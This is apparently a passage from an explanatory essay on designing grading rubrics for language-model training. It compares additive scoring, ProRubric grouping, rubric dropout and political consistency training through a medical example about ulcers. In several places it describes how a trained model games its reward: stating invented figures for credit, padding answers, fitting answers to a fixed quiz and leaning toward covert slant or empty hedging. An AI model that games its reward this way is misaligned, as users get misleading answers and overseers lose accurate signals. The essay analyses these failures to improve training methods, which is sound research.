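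Someone must also choose which trials and outcomes to include in the box, and Schwartz and Woloshin wrote a handbook to make those choices consistent. They had a financial interest as cofounders and shareholders of the company Informulary. Congress and the FDA's advisers on risk communication had asked the agency to consider adopting the box, but by 2013 the agency had said it needed at least another three to five years to decide.

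Even a Drug Facts Box can dilute a serious risk. The Abilify table in Sivanathan and Kakkar's experiments was Schwartz and Woloshin's own box, and removing some of its minor side effects raised the severity rating by 0.41 points, the largest difference in the five experiments. Including numbers therefore does not fully prevent a long list of side effects from diluting the serious ones. The boxes also report trial averages, so one would show the user with the past ulcer 8 extra serious bleeds per 1,000 people when the relevant figure is 16.

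## Rubrics that reward informing the reader

For a response to inform the user with the past ulcer, the rubric has to reward facts about that user's case. It also has to reward weighing the benefit and the risk by how large and how well supported each is, and putting the most important fact where the user will see it.

### Rewriting the five criteria

A designer can write these demands into the criteria themselves. In the ulcer rubric, the result might look like this.

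| Original criterion | Rewritten criterion |
|---|---|
| 1. Names a benefit | Says that the medicine prevents about 10 heart attacks per 1,000 people over five years |
| 2. Names a risk | Says, in the same units, that it causes about 16 serious bleeds among people who have had an ulcer |
| 3. States a limitation | Says that the 16 is an estimate, because it assumes that a past ulcer doubles the risk |
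| 4. Advises seeing a professional | Advises talking to a doctor before starting, and gives the ulcer as the reason |
| 5. Says that the ulcer raises this user's risk | Says so in the first two sentences, before any minor side effect |

An answer about hay fever tablets could not meet any of the reworded criteria, so boilerplate no longer earns credit. The ritual answer, which scored 0.8 on the original rubric, now scores zero. The short answer with the figures still scores 0.6 because it meets the first, second and fifth criteria. With the new wording, the more informative answer ranks higher even under additive scoring.

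An answer can meet all five in four sentences: "Your past ulcer makes this medicine riskier for you. Per 1,000 people with a past ulcer, it causes about 16 serious bleeds over five years and prevents about 10 heart attacks. The 16 is an estimate that assumes an ulcer doubles the risk. Talk to your doctor before you start, and mention the ulcer."

The main drawback of the new criteria is that writing them takes expertise. Anyone can write "names a risk", but somebody has to look up the figures for the new criteria for every question. With thousands of training questions, a developer would almost certainly ask a language model to write the criteria. A wrong figure in a criterion does more damage than a vague phrase, because the judge would withhold credit from correct answers and training would teach the model the error.

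Criteria about the weight of evidence can also be wrong. In 1983, a well-informed designer might have required answers to say that acid and stress cause ulcers. Recording a source and date beside each criterion would not prevent such mistakes, but it would make them easier to find later.

A model could also game the new wording by learning to state figures it does not know, since an answer without a number cannot earn the credit and a wrong guess is not penalized. The judge can check the guess against the figure in the criterion, but has nothing to check the answer's other numbers against. The answer could therefore sound more precise than the model's knowledge allows.

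Another loophole is that an answer could meet all five criteria and still conclude that the benefit and the risk roughly cancel out, because each criterion checks only that something is present.

### Credit for a whole group

Under conjunctive scoring, an answer earns credit for a group of criteria only if it meets all of them. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes a version called ProRubric, in which a language model sorts each question's criteria into two to five groups before training starts. Let qᵢ = 1 if the answer meets criterion i and 0 if it does not. For a criterion that describes a fault, qᵢ = 1 if the answer avoids the fault. The score of group k is

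Gₖ = the product of qᵢ over every criterion i in the group,

which is 1 only if every qᵢ in the group is 1. If Wₖ is the combined weight of the group's criteria, the reward is

R = (W₁G₁ + W₂G₂ + … + W_K G_K) / (W₁ + W₂ + … + W_K).

Grouping can reverse the order of the two answers without any change to the wording of the original ulcer criteria. Suppose the benefit, the risk and the ulcer warning (1, 2 and 5) form one group with a weight of 3, and the limitation and the referral (3 and 4) form another with a weight of 2. The ritual answer misses the ulcer warning, so it earns nothing for the first group and scores 2/5 = 0.4. The short answer completes the first group but earns nothing for the second, so it scores 3/5 = 0.6. Training now makes the short answer more likely.

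This depends on putting the right criteria together.

| Grouping of the original criteria | Ritual answer | Short answer |
|---|---|---|
| No groups (additive scoring) | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| {1, 2, 5} and {3, 4} | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| {1, 3, 5} and {2, 4} | 0.4 | 0 |
| All five in one group | 0 | 0 |

In the third row, the short answer lacks at least one item in each group, so it gets no points and the ritual answer's lead doubles. In the last row, neither answer gets any points, so training does not favor either one.

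A good grouping also changes which improvements raise the reward most. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the model names a benefit in 90% of its answers, names a risk in 90% and gives the ulcer warning in 5%, all independently. Under additive scoring, ten more percentage points on any one criterion add 0.02 to the expected reward. With the first grouping, ten more points on the ulcer warning add 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.049, while ten more on naming a benefit add only 0.6 × 0.9 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.003. However, training may still find few examples of the warning to reinforce, because grouping does not itself put the warning into the model's answers.

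ProRubric gives each group a failure clause, a sentence naming a fault that cancels the group's credit whatever else the answer contains. For the ulcer question, it could read, "Fails if the answer suggests that the benefit and the risk roughly cancel out for this user." This closes the loophole in the rewritten criteria, which an ordinary penalty would leave open because an answer could make up the lost points elsewhere.

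In practice, the language model that forms the groups rewrites each group as a paragraph ending in its failure clause, and the judge reads the paragraph and returns a single yes or no, without anyone multiplying the qᵢ together. The result therefore depends heavily on the judge's accuracy. In Mahmoud and colleagues' experiments, the most common error was crediting a two-part criterion when the answer met only one part, and a paragraph that combines eight criteria gives a judge more chances to make that error.

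The question from a user in pain after a car accident shows other ways grouping can go wrong. The generator sorted its 32 criteria into four groups.

| Group | Weight | Some of the faults that cancel its credit |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising an emergency | 59 | No advice to seek urgent care; no guidance on going without food and drink |
| Possible causes | 118 | Only harmless explanations; a definite diagnosis |
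| Tests to expect | 36 | No mention of CT scans of both regions |
| Clear communication | 20 | Unexplained jargon; no closing summary of the safety message |

Credit still adds up across groups, so an answer that never tells this user to seek urgent care could earn 174 of the 233 points, or 75%. The causes carry twice the weight of the emergency only because each group inherits the weights of its old criteria. The emergency group is also too strict, since an answer that plainly says "go to hospital now" but does not mention food and drink gets zero, the same as an answer with no urgent advice.

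A designer who wanted the most consequential points to be the most prominent would set the weights by hand. The urgent advice would form its own group, with more weight than the other three groups combined.

### What grouping changed in training

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B with ProRubric on the same medical questions they had used for additive scoring. Appropriateness is again the score on physicians' criteria about the main decision, and coverage is the score on the detailed criteria for each question.

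| Model | Appropriateness | Coverage | Average length in characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Additive scoring | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Additive scoring, half the response limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |
| ProRubric without failure clauses | 34.5 | 34.9 | 10,600 |

ProRubric raised appropriateness by 10.8 points over additive scoring without reducing coverage, whereas shortening the answers by 42% had barely helped. In the 8-billion-parameter model, appropriateness rose from 29.5 to 45.8. Both figures remain well below the untrained models' 54.1 and 62.5, so even with the better reward, training left the models worse at the main decision than no training. The researchers describe this as a trade-off between appropriateness and coverage.

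Part of the remaining loss comes from adding across groups, which still rewards extra material. When the researchers repeated their edits to the untrained model's answers, naming an item without discussing it raised the ProRubric reward by 2.2 points, down from 7.3 under additive scoring. Recommending a needless high-risk test now lowered it by 5.8. But deleting the answer's key recommendation lowered it by only 2.2, not much more than the 1.0-point change from a harmless paraphrase.

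ProRubric does not seem to reward prominence either. In 35 medical answers, adding material at the end raised the reward by 48.8 points and working it into the text raised it by 52.1, though the second version was also somewhat longer. A designer who wants the warning near the top has to require this in a criterion or a failure clause.

It is less clear that the strict all-or-nothing rule caused the improvement. Grading each group from 0 to 3 gave an appropriateness of 36.3, and one overall mark for the original checklist had done just as well, so the researchers do not claim that the strict rule is better. In all these methods, no criterion earns points by itself. An overall mark is the simplest, but a developer who uses it cannot see which criterion an answer failed.

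The most promising result in the appendices combines ProRubric with a penalty for drifting far from the starting model. With a moderate penalty, appropriateness reached 48.0 and coverage 30.5, and answers averaged 4,900 characters. Additive scoring with the same penalty reached only 27.9 for appropriateness and 27.7 for coverage. A stronger penalty raised ProRubric's appropriateness to 53.6, but the model had learned little, with coverage at 28.4. Results were uneven across settings, and one of the two comparisons the researchers had specified in advance missed its target.

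Other judges were less favourable to the ProRubric model. In blind comparisons without a rubric, DeepSeek-V4-Pro preferred the untrained model to the ProRubric model in 33% of decided pairs, and GPT-5.6-luna preferred it in 80%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro also wrote the groups, so it could be expected to favour answers from a model trained on them. But when a different model wrote the groups, appropriateness changed by less than two points.

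A reward that discourages padding can also discourage caveats that some users need. On ResearchQA, a test of answers to scholarly questions, the smaller ProRubric model scored 61.1, compared with 62.9 for additive scoring. The researchers say that the model tends to summarise the main approaches and occasionally leaves out niche cases. Niche cases can include unusual drug interactions, which will affect a few users.

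The criterion that the researchers added for staying on the question and suiting the user carries the same risk. The training judge marked it unmet in 54.0% of the untrained model's answers. Adding rubric terms to those answers raised the figure to 81.7%, but deleting the sentence with the main advice raised it only to 57.1%, about the same as paraphrasing did. A model trained on this criterion could therefore improve its score by cutting text regardless of what the text was for.

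### Multiplying balance by substance

None of those rubrics was about balance. Phan, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training*, come closest to testing a reward for it. They study what they call covert political bias, in which a model takes no open position but treats one side more gently than the other. For instance, GPT-5.5 gave a long list of harms when asked to criticise Christianity, but when asked to criticise Islam, it refused a "blanket attack" and offered a shorter, more qualified critique.

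Political Consistency Training uses two kinds of prompt. Half are open requests such as "Tell me about Nancy Pelosi". For each of these topics, Gemini 3.1 Pro first wrote one answer with a hidden left-wing slant and one with a hidden right-wing slant. During training, the same model judged each new answer on a scale from 1 (as slanted as the left-wing example) to 5 (as slanted as the right-wing one), with 3 as balanced. The judge also used a list of 38 slanting techniques, including false balance and burying information in the middle of a paragraph.

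The judge gives a second score, from 0 to 2, for substance. An answer that lists facts without evaluating anything gets 0. An answer with some evidence but an empty conclusion, such as "this is a complex issue", gets 1. To get 2, an answer has to reach a real conclusion, even if qualified. Phan and colleagues convert both scores into points and multiply them.

| | No evaluation | Empty conclusion | Real conclusion |
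|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 4 × 0 = 0 | 4 × 1 = 4 | 4 × 3 = 12 |
| Somewhat slanted | 2 × 0 = 0 | 2 × 1 = 2 | 2 × 3 = 6 |
| Strongly slanted | 1 × 0 = 0 | 1 × 1 = 1 | 1 × 3 = 3 |

Adding the points would have given a balanced answer with no evaluation 4 + 0 = 4, the same as a strongly slanted answer with a real conclusion (1 + 3). Multiplying them gives the balanced answer 0. With yes-or-no scores, multiplying is the same as conjunctive scoring. But in this table, a balanced answer with an empty conclusion still earns 4, more than a substantive answer with a strong slant, so a model that cannot yet write without slant has some reason to fall back on "this is a complex issue".

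The other half of the prompts ask the model how good or bad something is, such as "Tell me how good stricter gun control laws are for public safety". For these prompts, the judge scores only helpfulness and gives low marks for refusing, moralising or giving both sides when the user asked for one.

Phan and colleagues trained the model Qwen3-14B on about 500 prompts of each kind. They gave it matched requests about 50 pairs of subjects, such as gun control and Second Amendment rights, and had GPT-5.5 grade the answers. Sentiment Consistency measures how similar the model's language and framing are for the two subjects, and Helpfulness Consistency measures how fully it does what the user asked.

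| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Sentiment Consistency | 20.9% | 61.5% |
| Helpfulness Consistency | 51.6% | 95.1% |

Both scores ended above those of every other model compared, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. They also rose under three other judges, although Sentiment Consistency reached only 45.2% after training when DeepSeek V4 Pro was the judge. On a separate public test of whether a model helps equally with opposing political requests, the score rose from 82% to 98%. All the judges were language models.

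Phan and colleagues say that rewarding balanced rhetoric without the second score pushes a model towards hedging, refusals and both-sides answers. This is what we would expect from the arithmetic of easy criteria. But neither the main text nor the appendices report a training run with balance as the only reward, so they did not test the claim directly.

The researchers' nearest evidence comes from an experiment in which they added instructions to their requests. They used the text on even-handedness that Anthropic gives Claude Opus 4.7 in its own chat product and has published. With this text, Sentiment Consistency rose from 39.3% to 50.8% and Helpfulness Consistency fell from 64.3% to 52.4%. This fits the claim, but the fall is partly due to how helpfulness is scored, because the text includes an instruction to end persuasive writing with opposing perspectives and the helpfulness judge marks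 answers down for discussing them at length. The experiment also tests how a model behaves when told to be balanced, which may differ from what it learns when trained with a reward. Training on the balance score alone, with everything else the same, would be an inexpensive way to settle the question.

The reward for substance can produce overconfidence. To earn the highest score for substance, an answer has to commit to a judgement, even on a topic where an honest expert would decline to give one. The instructions for the helpfulness judge list dates, statistics and court cases as signs of a good answer but do not tell the judge to check them, so a small model could earn credit with invented figures. Phan and colleagues did guard against exaggerated language in training by withholding the top helpfulness mark from answers that use it. The trained model also continued to mention the other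 side, volunteering opposing views in 43% of its answers, compared with 39% before training.

A deeper limit is that the reward is highest for an answer midway between a left-wing and a right-wing one, but on a question of fact the truth may lie at one end. Phan and colleagues say that their method leaves consensus positions alone, and the instructions for writing the slanted examples forbid incorrect claims. But their tests use pairs of subjects such as Barack Obama and Ronald Reagan, which cannot show how the model would answer a question such as whether vaccines cause autism.

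The slanted examples also have to be slanted equally, because the model learns whatever midpoint they define. When the researchers checked possible sources for these examples, 55% of GPT-5.5's pairs were hard or impossible to tell apart. They chose Gemini 3.1 Pro, whose pairs were usable 98% of the time. A language model made that assessment too, and the researchers say they have not tried examples written and labelled by people.

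### Hiding some of the criteria

*Rubric Dropout* leaves each rubric's criteria unchanged, but its reward ignores a random share of them at every training step, always keeping at least three. The same remaining criteria apply to all answers to a question, so their scores stay comparable. The idea is that a model cannot rely on a trick for satisfying one criterion if that criterion often does not count.

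The researchers trained models of up to 8 billion parameters on medical and science questions, using GPT-4o-mini as the judge. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, also graded answers to questions from other collections. The table gives the stronger judge's scores for the largest model, both at its best point and averaged over steps 400 to 600.

| | All criteria | About half ignored at each step |
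|---|---|---|
| Medical, best point | 31.2% | 31.5% |
| Medical, late average | 28.2% | 30.1% |
| Science, best point | 67.5% | 69.8% |
| Science, late average | 50.4% | 57.4% |

The method helped mainly late in training, when ordinary training was making the answers worse, and it slowed the decline without stopping it. In science, the score fell 16.4 points from its peak with half the criteria hidden, compared with 21.5 points with none hidden. The share of criteria that the training judge credited but the stronger judge rejected fell from 37.3% to 29.5%. Hiding 60% of the criteria gave a slightly worse medical score than hiding none. The researchers ran each setting once, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

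Dropout would not fix the original ulcer rubric. If the reward ignores two of the five criteria, ten sets of three can remain. The ritual answer scores higher than the short answer on five of them, ties on four, and loses only when the remaining criteria are the benefit, the risk and the ulcer. On average, hiding criteria at random favors the same answer as the full rubric and adds noise to the reward.

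That noise falls unevenly. Suppose the reward ignores each criterion with probability f, and compare two habits, one that helps an answer meet a single criterion and one that helps it meet n criteria of the same weight. For the second habit, the ratio of the average gain to its random variation is

√(n(1 − f)/f).

With f = 0.5, the ratio is 1 for a habit that helps on one criterion and 3 for a habit that helps on nine. The researchers see this as a reason to expect dropout to weaken narrow tricks. But general padding may help on nine criteria while the ulcer warning helps on one, so in theory dropout could protect the padding and make the signal for the most important fact noisier.

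The results do not support this fear, at least for the largest model. Context-awareness criteria assess whether an answer fits the person's situation, and the share that this model met rose from 31.3% to 44.0% when half the criteria were hidden. The share hardly changed for the 4-billion-parameter model (34.0% and 34.5%).

Rubrics often contain near-duplicates, such as "advises seeing a doctor" and "recommends professional evaluation". If the reward ignores each with probability 0.5, it ignores both only a quarter of the time, and the stock sentence still earns credit the rest of the time. The researchers therefore also tried hiding similar criteria together, which further improved scores from the stronger judge in both subjects and at every model size. Giving more weight to the criteria on which sampled answers differed most had the opposite effect. The average medical score late in training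 was 27.0%, lower than with ordinary training.

A developer can also try to fix the rubric before training starts, as *RubricArmor* proposes. For the ulcer question, a simple check would be to write four answers by hand: the ritual one, the short one with the figures, one that says the two sides cancel out, and one with the warning hidden in a paragraph on dosage. If the rubric does not rank the second answer first, it needs more work. The check takes little effort, but it covers only faults that someone has thought of, and training may well expose others.

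### Asking readers what they learned

All of these methods still rely on a judge who looks at the text. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* proposes studies with human participants as a next step. The most direct study would have people read an answer, then ask them three questions after the answer is taken away.

1. What is the most serious risk of this medicine for you?
2. Out of 1,000 people like you, about how many would it harm in that way?
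3. What would you do before taking the first tablet?

A reader counts as informed only if all three replies are right, with a reasonable margin of error allowed for the number. Developers could then check for gaming by comparing the share of informed readers with the rubric score before and after training.

Some readers should imagine that they have had an ulcer and others that they have not, and each group should read answers written for its case. The right number is then about 16 for the first group and 8 for the second, so a model that gives everyone the same frightening warning will fail half the test. A third group should reply without reading any answer, because some people already know that ulcers and bleeding are linked.

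Older research has used measures of this kind. Schwartz and Woloshin tested whether people could read the figures in a Drug Facts Box and choose the better drug, and Koehler asked readers how much they thought experts agreed. But Sivanathan and Kakkar's experiment with a drug commercial showed that testing what readers remember is not enough.

The test therefore also needs a decision, but the right decision depends on what a person values. One solution is to tell half the readers to assume that a heart attack and a serious bleed are equally bad, and the other half that a heart attack is twice as bad as a serious bleed.

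| | No past ulcer | Past ulcer |
|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | Take it (10 against 8) | Refuse it (10 against 16) |
| Heart attack twice as bad | Take it (20 against 8) | Take it (20 against 16) |

A model that steered everyone towards or away from the medicine would do badly in at least one cell. Paying readers for choices that fit the values they were given would encourage them to take the task seriously. Newall and Parker similarly paid participants for their choice of funds.

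People are too slow and expensive to supply the training reward itself. Each run in the ProRubric experiments scored eight answers to each of 64 questions at every step for 300 steps, or 153,600 answers. But a developer could afford to test the model on readers at a few points during training. Reliably detecting a rise in the share of informed readers from 50% to 60% takes about 385 people per group, so testing the untrained model and then a new version every 50 steps would take seven groups, or about 2,700 readers. The early tests would matter most, since the largest fall in appropriateness under additive scoring came in the first 50 steps.

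A language model could stand in for the reader during training. It would be given the answer without the rubric and reply to the same questions, and correct replies would earn the answer a reward. But a model processes the whole answer, including warnings that a person would miss. Giving it only the first 200 words, roughly what people read in 50 seconds, would keep later warnings from earning any reward. The model may also have learned the medical facts already and reply correctly even when the answer contains no information. Asking about invented drugs with invented figures would prevent that.

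The model being trained could learn to include only what the quiz tests. If the questions never change, it would score best by stating the three expected facts and leaving out everything else, including a caveat about a drug interaction that matters to one reader in fifty. Changing the questions from case to case, and sometimes asking about a rarer danger, would make the quiz harder to game.

This kind of rubric also depends on someone writing a correct answer key. If the key says 8 bleeds when the true number is 16, readers who confidently believe 8 will count as informed, and an answer that gives the true figure will appear to have misled its readers.
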